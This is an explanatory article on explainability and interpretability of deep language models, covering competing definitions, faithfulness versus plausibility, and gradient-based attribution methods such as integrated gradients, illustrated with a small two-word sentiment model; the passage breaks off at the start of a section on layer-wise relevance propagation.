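# Explainability and interpretability of deep language models: definitions, methods and trust

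## What is a deep language model, and what is there to explain?

Research on the explainability and interpretability of language models looks for ways to tell people how a neural network got from the text it received to the output it produced. Some researchers use the two words interchangeably and others draw a line between them. The need is practical. Systems that process language already feed into decisions in health, commerce and law, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the networks behind them as highly effective and opaque. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.)

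A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a label, a score or more text. Textbooks often define the term more narrowly. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines one as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, which chat assistants do repeatedly. The broader definition also covers classifiers, such as a network that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

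A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. The constants in that arithmetic are its parameters, which a training program adjusts to reduce the network's errors on examples. It does this using gradients, which measure how much one number in the computation, such as the error, would change if another, such as a parameter, changed slightly. "Deep" means the network has many layers, each working on the results of the previous one.

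### From a text to a score

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 draft) traces the words "thanks for all the" through a transformer, the standard design for large language models. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary, which gives 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, a twelve-word German title in the 2026 draft becomes 27 tokens.

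The token number only identifies a row in a table inside the model, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Row 5 holds the embedding of "thanks", a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, built for machine translation, in which each list had 512 numbers. The model then adds information about position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give it the same three lists.

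The lists then pass through the layers. Each layer has two main steps, an attention step that mixes information from other tokens into each list and a feed-forward step that then transforms each list separately. Each step adds its result to the list, so changes accumulate from layer to layer. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers to process the source sentence and six more to produce the translation. The largest version of GPT-3, a later model from OpenAI, had 96.

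Attention is a technical name for a weighted sum and implies nothing about awareness. From each token's list the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of each available token *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √*d*

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and *d* is the length of the lists, 64 in the original transformer. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. Every layer contains several of these computations, called heads, side by side, and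 Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

Jurafsky and Martin show why a model needs this step with two sentences: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second, but the embedding table has only one row for "it". They point out that attention is the only component of a layer that takes in information from other tokens. Models that write from left to right can use only earlier tokens, so the list for "it" may contain information about both the chicken and the road. Other models also use later tokens.

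After the last layer, a text-writing model uses the final list of numbers for the last token, here "the", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, including the probability that the next word is "fish". A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A classifier needs only a smaller last step, with one score for each label or a single score whose sign separates favourable from unfavourable.

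### Why publishing the parameters explains so little

This arithmetic is public, and for some models the parameters are too. Meta has released all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. Reading them at one per second would take about 12,800 years. Jurafsky and Martin say current models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

Size makes a transformer hard to understand, but the greater difficulty is that a single parameter has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on the numbers it multiplies, and those depend on the text and on all the layers below. A decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, can be large and still make sense at each point, because every branching is a rule such as "does the review contain the word *awful*?" Even the small transformer of 2017 cannot be understood by inspecting its numbers. A text of 100 tokens produces 480,000 attention weights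 in its first six layers (eight heads per layer, with 100 by 100 weights in each head), and each feed-forward step has over two million parameters. Someone could check every multiplication for a film review, find no mistake, and still be unable to say why the model classified the review as unfavourable.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, count "simply print all weights" as an explanation, at arguably the lowest possible level of abstraction. The printout is complete, but people who ask for an explanation want one or two causes picked out of a very large number. Any useful explanation of a language model therefore leaves out nearly everything, and the choice of what to keep can be wrong. After years of research, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, still say that people generally cannot understand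 how a model arrives at its next token.

### What a person may be asking

Madsen and colleagues use three film reviews as a running example. Their sentiment classifier correctly labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a probability of 0.91, and "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with a probability of 0.95. It misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive, giving the true label, negative, a probability of only 0.18.

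A local explanation accounts for one output, for example that the model misjudged this review because the word *handsome* pushed the score up. Madsen and colleagues distinguish asking which words mattered most, which training examples influenced the prediction, and what change to the input would break it. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example that praise before the word *but* usually counts for less. The director of the suspense drama would want a local explanation, while a developer who has to repair the classifier probably needs a global one.

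What a model has learned is easy to confuse with why it gives a particular output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, warn against inferring that a model uses whatever information it contains. They cite an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that language models encoded grammatical features such as tense and number even though these were irrelevant to the task's labels. Finding that a sentiment classifier encodes tense, for example, is not enough to explain its outputs.

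An explanation also doesn't settle whether an output is right. A correct answer can have a bad cause. In one standard test, a model receives two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first, as "it rains today" follows from "it rains heavily today". Lyu and colleagues report that models do decently on such tests when they receive only the second sentence. Since they can't compare the two sentences, they are relying on patterns in how people wrote the test. A wrong answer can also have a good explanation, such as an accurate account of what caused the suspense-drama error.

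Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure after training, such as a program that takes a finished sentiment classifier and highlights words in the review. An inherently interpretable model is designed so that people can follow specified parts of how it reaches an output, as when a reader traces a review down the branches of a small decision tree. Post-hoc methods work on existing models without affecting their performance, whereas designing for interpretability means changing the architecture and retraining, which is demanding when the model is huge. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verification like any other, even if such a model sounds like the safer choice. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had taken for a built-in explanation before later work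 cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the confusion between two ways an explanation can be good. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. If a classifier marked a review down because of the word "the", hardly anyone would find the faithful explanation plausible. They would find it more plausible that the classifier relied on the word "unfulfilling", even though that explanation is false.

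Lyu and colleagues describe two extremes of explanation. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were instead asked which words they would go by themselves, and their answers were presented to them as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, though it would have nothing to do with the model. Real systems can come close to this second extreme when developers train a second network on explanations that people wrote, so that it produces a sentence justifying each output of the first. The training rewards resemblance to human reasons, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the sentence matches the first network's computation.

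Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, its plausibility increases the harm, because an implausible one would have made the judge more cautious.

Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their decisions would improve, even though every display would misrepresent what the model did.

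An odd-looking explanation is also hard to interpret. If it ranks "the" and "a" above "awesome", the model may really depend on those little words, perhaps because of an accident in its training data, or it may depend on "awesome" and the explanation may be wrong. Readers cannot tell which is true from what seems reasonable to them, so researchers have had to devise tests of faithfulness that do not rely on human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests on every input, since an explanation loses information by simplifying. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and given inputs.

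### Why text is harder to explain than images

Many explanation methods give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In a photograph the parts are pixels, and a person can see that the highlighted ones cover a dog's ear, for example. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, explain why this is harder with text. The network computes with embeddings, whose individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. In a typical embedding, the same position is active for unrelated kinds of words, so it would not help to learn that the 212th number of "unfulfilling" had a large effect.

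The usual remedy is to report results for whole words, but a word combines grammar, meaning and context. If a method singles out "bank", the reader still has to guess whether the result reflects the word's role as a noun, its financial meaning or information from the surrounding sentence. The relevant words in a text may also be scattered, whereas the relevant pixels in an image often form a patch, and the effect of one word can depend entirely on another. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the word "pond", nine words before "bank", indicates that the bank is a strip of ground.

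Text is also discrete. An experimenter can make a pixel one per cent darker and see how the output changes, but cannot change the word "bad" by one per cent.

### A model with two words

The dependence of one word on another is already present in a model small enough to write out in full. Let the input be the text "not bad", and let the model compute a sentiment score in which positive numbers mean a favourable text:

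*f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*

Here *n* is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* is defined the same way for "bad", so there are four possible inputs.

| Text | *n* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Each word alone makes the text unfavourable, but together they make it mildly favourable, much as in English. The term 5*nb* produces this effect because it is zero unless both words are present.

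Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 if "bad" is absent, but raises it by 4, from −3 to +1, if "bad" is present. Similarly, adding "bad" lowers the score by 3 if "not" is absent and raises it by 2 if "not" is present. We can't state either word's effect without mentioning the other, even though the model has only three parameters and we can see all of them.

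## What is the difference between explainability and interpretability?

Researchers have not agreed on how explainability differs from interpretability. Two recent documents, one from a US standards agency and one from Stanford University, nearly swap the two words' meanings. Most definitions would make the two-word sentiment model *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb* interpretable, because its whole computation fits on one line. But some researchers would hesitate to call it explainable, because they keep that word for models that nobody can read directly.

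El Zini and Awad use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably and refer readers to other work for definitions. Using the terms interchangeably is common, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions. It does little harm in El Zini and Awad's survey because they separately classify methods by whether they build an inherently interpretable model or are applied post hoc to a trained one.

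Dictionaries don't distinguish the two words either. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) used the Merriam-Webster entry for "interpret" to define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms the person understands. This defines interpretability in terms of explanation, which they concede still lacks a formal definition. It also doesn't specify whether the explanation has to describe the model accurately.

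Some definitions suggest a way to test interpretability. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) cites Miller for defining it as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim and colleagues for defining it as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. Someone who has run hundreds of reviews through a sentiment classifier might predict its labels well without knowing what causes them, while a developer who has found the cause of one wrong label may be unable to predict the next.

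### A readable model, or a procedure for an unreadable one

Many machine learning researchers call a model "interpretable" if people can understand it directly and "explainable" if it needs a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to be useful to someone or to respect what people know about the subject. For example, a designer might require that a predicted risk never falls when a certain measurement rises. In Rudin's account of current usage, an explanation is a second model that imitates an opaque one.

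Rudin thinks interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition, because what makes a model interpretable depends on the domain. Using few variables often helps for tables of meaningful measurements, since people can handle only about seven items at once, but it does not help in other domains.

In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of how researchers track the origins of training data, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as a passive property, the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals. They define explainability as the active processes used to produce reasons that people can follow. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, makes nearly the same distinction between internal workings and external methods. Neither definition considers how the model was designed, whereas Rudin's interpretable model is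 readable because somebody constrained it.

### Lipton's kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton had already argued that "interpretability" covers several ideas. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it after training. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) restates this as the difference between how a model functions internally and how it behaves. Under Lipton's definitions, what Rudin calls explanation is therefore one form of interpretability.

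Lipton further divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as they easily can with the two-word model. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the two-word model, for example, −3 is the effect of "bad" when "not" is absent. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep learning.

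A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, though people usually consider rules and trees readable. A decomposable model can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, a model without those inputs may associate vaccination with higher flu risk. The weight looks intuitive in both versions, but a reader who took it as the vaccine's effect would be wrong in one of them.

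Post-hoc interpretability includes verbal reasons, saliency maps and comparisons with similar cases. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the brain processes that led to it, and those processes may differ from the ones that produce the reasons. Anyone who wants models to be interpretable in the way human decision-makers are is therefore asking for post-hoc interpretability rather than transparency.

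### Explainability as the stronger demand

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, argue that people need explainability as well as interpretability to trust an opaque model. In their scheme, every explainable model is interpretable, but the reverse does not always hold. Rudin uses the terms very differently. For her, a model needs explaining because it is not interpretable.

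Gilpin and colleagues evaluate explanations by their interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals in terms simple and meaningful enough for its users to understand, so interpretability depends partly on who the users are. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. Completeness resembles faithfulness, but a description can let people predict a model's outputs in many situations without matching how the model computes them.

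More complete explanations tend to be harder to understand. A full printout of a neural network's parameters and operations is complete but unreadable, while the descriptions people find easiest to understand often have little predictive power.

The two-word model shows the trade-off on a small scale. The rule "a text is unfavourable if it contains *bad*" is easy to remember, but it matches the model on only two of the four possible texts, since it fails on "not" and "not bad". The rule "a text is unfavourable if it contains exactly one of the two words" matches on all four, but only the formula also gives the scores. The formula is short enough to read, so we don't have to choose between a simple description and a complete one, as we do for a transformer.

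Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by how it performs along the whole range from the simplest description to the most complete. They also consider it unethical to present a simplified description in order to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They cite Herman's warning that people favour simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on human ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

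Their own definition is open to this danger. It describes explainable models as able to summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, or give insight into the causes of decisions. Since a model needs to do only one of these, it could qualify by gaining trust with a convincing but false explanation. The separate requirement of completeness has to exclude such models.

### "How" and "why"

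The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

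NIST refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) for the background to these definitions. The paper draws on experiments about how people understand numbers and texts. One of its examples is a warning light in a car. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

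An explanation and an interpretation of the same output can differ greatly. In one medical example, a system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms and their weights, which together give a 5 to 10 per cent probability that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. Broniatowski thinks explanations suit engineers who have to debug a system, while interpretations suit people who have to act on its output. Interpretability in this sense concerns what an output means to someone, so examining the model's internal workings is not always the way to achieve it.

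*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns the questions the other way round, using "interpretability" for how language models operate in general and "explainability" for why they produce particular outputs. It lists research on internal mechanisms under interpretability, and feature attribution and written reasons under explainability.

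The two pairs of definitions are not exact mirror images, because they use "why" in different senses. Ziems and colleagues use it to ask for the cause of an output, whereas NIST uses it to ask for the output's significance in view of the system's purpose. Both would call the weighted list of symptoms explainability, although NIST would say it answers "how" and Ziems and colleagues would say it answers "why". NIST would also call a general account of how a model works explainability, but Ziems and colleagues would call it interpretability. In ordinary English, "why did the system advise against antibiotics?" can be a request for a mechanism, a cause or a purpose, so the choice of "how" or "why" doesn't reliably show which kind of answer is wanted.

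### An umbrella term in the international specification

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission addressed the problem in a technical specification, TS 6254. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt explainability as the umbrella term. They want the guidance to be usable whichever term a regulation contains. They define a system as explainable if a given audience can comprehend the reasons for its behaviour.

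The specification's title contains both words, but the list of definitions in its draft, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, has no entry for interpretability alone. The draft does define intrinsic interpretability, which a model has if its structure or content represents its decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the structure is not enough, and a note adds that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. The draft also defines an interpretation as what a person reaches by understanding the reasons for a decision, whether or not someone else explains them.

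The draft's distinction between a rationale and a justification is less conspicuous but has larger consequences. A rationale identifies causes that actually affected a decision, while a justification gives sufficient information for choosing the decision without assuming anything about what affected the system. Suppose a classifier labels "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative. The words "never feel anything" justify the label whether or not the classifier used them, but they are a rationale only if it did. The draft allows an explanation to express either one, so a system could count as explainable based on explanations that are not faithful.

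The table gives the wording of the main definitions.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, 2016 | Transparency ("how does the model work?") or post-hoc interpretability ("what else can the model tell me?") | No separate definition of explainability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017 | "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | Formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" |
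| Gilpin and colleagues, 2018 | "describe the internals of a system in a way that is understandable to humans" | "models that are able to summarize the reasons for neural network behavior", gain trust or give insight into causes |
| Rudin, 2018 | "constrained in model form", to be useful or to obey domain knowledge | A separate model "supposed to replicate most of the behavior of a black box" |
| Broniatowski, 2021 | "a human's ability to make sense, or derive meaning, from a given stimulus" | "a description of how a model's outcome came to be" |
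| El Zini and Awad, 2022 | Same as explainability | Same as interpretability |
| NIST, 2023 | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Part of explainability | "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" |
| Hohensinner and colleagues, 2026 | "a passive property of a model" | "active processes which produce human-understandable reasons" |
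| Kancharla, 2026 | "how easily a human can understand the internal workings of a model" | "methods that provide external insights into model behaviour" |
| Ziems and colleagues, 2026 | "how LLMs operate in general settings" | "causal explanations for why LLMs produce specific behaviors, decisions, or outcomes" |

### Three systems and their verdicts

Rudin describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using only age and the number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. The list is interpretable by Rudin's definition. In Lipton's terms, it is also simulatable, because a clerk could apply it by hand, and decomposable, because every rule is about something familiar. Gilpin and colleagues could reasonably call it explainable too, because it describes the model completely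 and people can read it. In Rudin's usage, however, there is nothing to explain because there is no second model.

Under NIST's definitions, the list is explainable because its mechanism is plain. But it is not fully interpretable until the judge also knows what the prediction means for the decision, for instance whether it covers an arrest for any offence or only for violent ones. The model that Rudin offers as a clear case of interpretability could therefore fail to fully meet NIST's definition.

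The papers differ more in how they classify a transformer with SHAP scores. SHAP is a post-hoc method that estimates a number for each input part's contribution by comparing the model's outputs with different parts missing. Kancharla applied it to DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to label short sentences as positive or negative. With these scores, the model is explainable but hardly interpretable by the definitions of Kancharla and of Hohensinner and colleagues. Ziems and colleagues also list SHAP under explainability, and for Rudin the model is still a black box.

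Gilpin and colleagues' scales lead to almost the opposite conclusion from Kancharla's. Word scores are easy to read, so the explanation is interpretable. But the scores for one sentence do little to help anyone anticipate the label of another, so the explanation is far from complete, and the case for calling the model explainable is weak. Kancharla's scores also varied noticeably from run to run and with small changes in the set-up. NIST's wording could support either conclusion. It advises improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, and word scores may be such a description, though they reveal very little of the mechanism.

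The last system is a transformer in which researchers have traced some of the circuits, which are groups of internal parts that carry out a step of the computation. Suppose they know how it handles "not" before an adjective and little else. Ziems and colleagues would call this progress in interpretability, while under NIST's definitions it would be progress in explainability. Rudin would not call the model interpretable, because nobody constrained its form. By Hohensinner and colleagues' definition, the model seems to have become more interpretable even though none of its parameters changed, which is odd for a passive property.

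Lipton's scheme fits this case better. Circuit tracing happens after training but aims for transparency, and Lipton warns that the division between transparency and post-hoc analysis is not absolute, because some post-hoc analyses try to uncover what the parameters do. ISO/IEC's umbrella term covers the rule list, the SHAP scores and the traced circuits, provided the intended audience can follow them.

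### What an undefined word costs

A buyer who asks only for an "explainable" system could receive any of these, although they allow very different checks. An auditor can test the three-rule list against every possible combination of age and past crimes. With SHAP scores, the auditor gets a set of numbers for each case and still has to find out whether they are faithful to the model.

The same gap can appear in law. Broniatowski quotes the preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In another of his examples, an algorithm rejects someone who wants to rent a flat. One possible explanation gives the model's coefficients and shows that the applicant's probability of success fell below the threshold. Another is that the applicant has no rental history. The coefficients let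 an expert check the calculation but are useless to most applicants. The second explanation gives the applicant something to act on, but it would not show whether, say, a home address had also counted. Both are explanations in the ordinary sense of the word. Lipton wrote in 2016 that it was an open question what form such explanations should take, and how anyone could prove them correct and not merely appeasing.

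Legislators can avoid much of this by stating the duty directly, as in a US rule that Broniatowski also quotes. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to disclose their principal reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not satisfy the rule.

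Researchers can't test claims about interpretability if the word is undefined. Lipton's example is the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, which is true if interpretability means algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one that relies on heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often declare a type of model interpretable and then look for the best model of that type, assuming that people know interpretability when they see it. That approach gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples. They suggest experiments instead, such as giving people an explanation and a new input and asking them to predict the model's output.

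The phrase "black box" is also ambiguous. ISO/IEC list two meanings: a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box, which lacks intrinsic interpretability. Llama 3.1 405B is opaque, but it is not closed because its parameters are published. A list of three rules that a company kept secret would be closed without being opaque, since people could read it if the company published it.

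The terms *inherently interpretable* model and *post-hoc* explanation are safer because they name the property or the procedure. The rule list is inherently interpretable, while SHAP scores and traced circuits are post-hoc explanations of a model that is not. From here on, "explainability" and "interpretability" on their own refer only to the field in general.

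## How do saliency maps score the words in a text?

A saliency map highlights each word of a text according to a number that represents the word's contribution to the model's output. Most maps get these numbers from gradients, which are also used in training to adjust the model's parameters. For a saliency map, the parameters stay fixed, and the gradient measures how an output score would change if the input changed slightly.

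Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which every pixel has a fixed weight and a large weight means that the pixel matters a lot. A deep network has no such weights, but near any one image its score behaves almost like a linear model's:

score(*x*) ≈ *w* · *x* + *c*

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *w* is the gradient at that image and *c* is a constant. The larger a pixel's gradient, the more a small change to that pixel would move the score. A program computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which works through every layer from the output to the input.

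A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value. A word in a language model has hundreds or thousands of gradients, one for each number in its embedding.

### From a list of gradients to one number per word

One common way to reduce the list to one number is to measure its overall size, for instance by adding up the absolute values. The result can never be negative, so, as Madsen and colleagues point out, such a map can't separate words that raised the score from words that lowered it. In "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", "handsome" and "unfulfilling" could be highlighted in the same colour.

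Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, the two reductions can rank the same words in opposite order:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Sum of absolute gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handsome | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
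| drama | (2, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The argument for multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models, where weight times value is exactly what an input adds to the score. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that the input is not part of the model, so multiplying by it may make the explanation less faithful.

In the two-word model, *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*, the gradient is −1 + 5*b* for "not" and −3 + 5*n* for "bad". At the full text "not bad", *n* and *b* are both 1, so the gradient is 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Multiplying the gradient by the input leaves these scores unchanged because both inputs are 1.

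These numbers match the effect of deleting either word from the full text, but they add up to 6 when the score is 1, because each includes the whole effect of the term 5*nb*. Someone looking at the map would see two favourable words and no sign that "bad" on its own scores −3. Attention causes a related problem in real models. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient times input fails to preserve totals inside attention heads, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

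### Integrated gradients

In the two-word model, the gradient matches the effect of deleting a word only because the score changes at a constant rate as that word is phased out. In a real network, the rate varies and can drop to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient map gives the function's only input a score of zero. Similarly, a review can contain so much praise that slightly changing any one word barely affects the score.

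Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a score other than zero. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and collects the gradients on the way:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

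The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average gradient along the line between them. In the example with the flat stretch, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. For text, a program repeats this calculation for every number in the embeddings and adds up the results for each token.

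The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, makes each score a share of a known total. It therefore gives the size and sign of a score a meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Completeness also implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire difference.

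For "not bad", the natural baseline is the empty text, where *n* and *b* are both 0. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the full text, both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −1 + 5α, which rises from −1 to 4 and averages 1.5. The gradient for "bad" is −3 + 5α, which rises from −3 to 2 and averages −0.5. These averages are the two words' scores, and they add up to 1, as completeness requires.

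So "bad" scores +2 with the plain gradient but −0.5 with integrated gradients. The plain gradient uses only the end point of the line. Integrated gradients averages over the whole line, and the gradient for "bad" is negative for the first 60 per cent, where "not" is still too weak to reverse it, and positive for the last 40 per cent. This is equivalent to dividing the joint effect of 5 equally between the words, which gives "bad" 2.5, not enough to offset the −3 it contributes by itself. Both numbers describe the model accurately. The +2 is the effect of having "bad" in a text that already contains "not", whereas the −0.5 is a share of the total score. A coloured map doesn't show which of these its colours represent.

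Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. The method gave high scores to sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions about numbers. It also indicated that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a coincidence in the data that a developer would want to know about.

### Choosing a baseline and a number of steps

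A baseline should produce a score near zero and contain no information. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs and all-zero embeddings for text. They acknowledge that no text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. Other researchers use padding tokens, the meaningless filler that brings texts to equal length. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average input, samples from the training data and, for sentences, a paraphrase.

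The choice of baseline can decide the result. If the baseline for "not bad" is the text "bad", then "not" gets 4 and "bad" gets 0. If the baseline is "not", then "bad" gets 2 and "not" gets 0. Completeness holds in both cases, because the difference to be explained also changes. Partly for this reason, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. In ordinary use, nobody knows the right attribution, so there is no criterion for choosing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the map.

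The straight line is also an assumption. A path that brings in "not" fully before "bad" would give scores of −1 and 2, which also sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths, as SHAP does, can also meet this requirement but give different scores. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the 1, while the average over paths gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

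A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, which for "not bad" gives:

| Steps | "not" | "bad" | Total (should be 1) |
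|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.625 | −0.375 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.525 | −0.475 | 1.05 |

Using one step is the same as gradient times input. With five steps, the word "bad" seems to have no effect, and the error is detectable only because the total is wrong.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, gets its totals right in another way. It starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

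*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*zᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*

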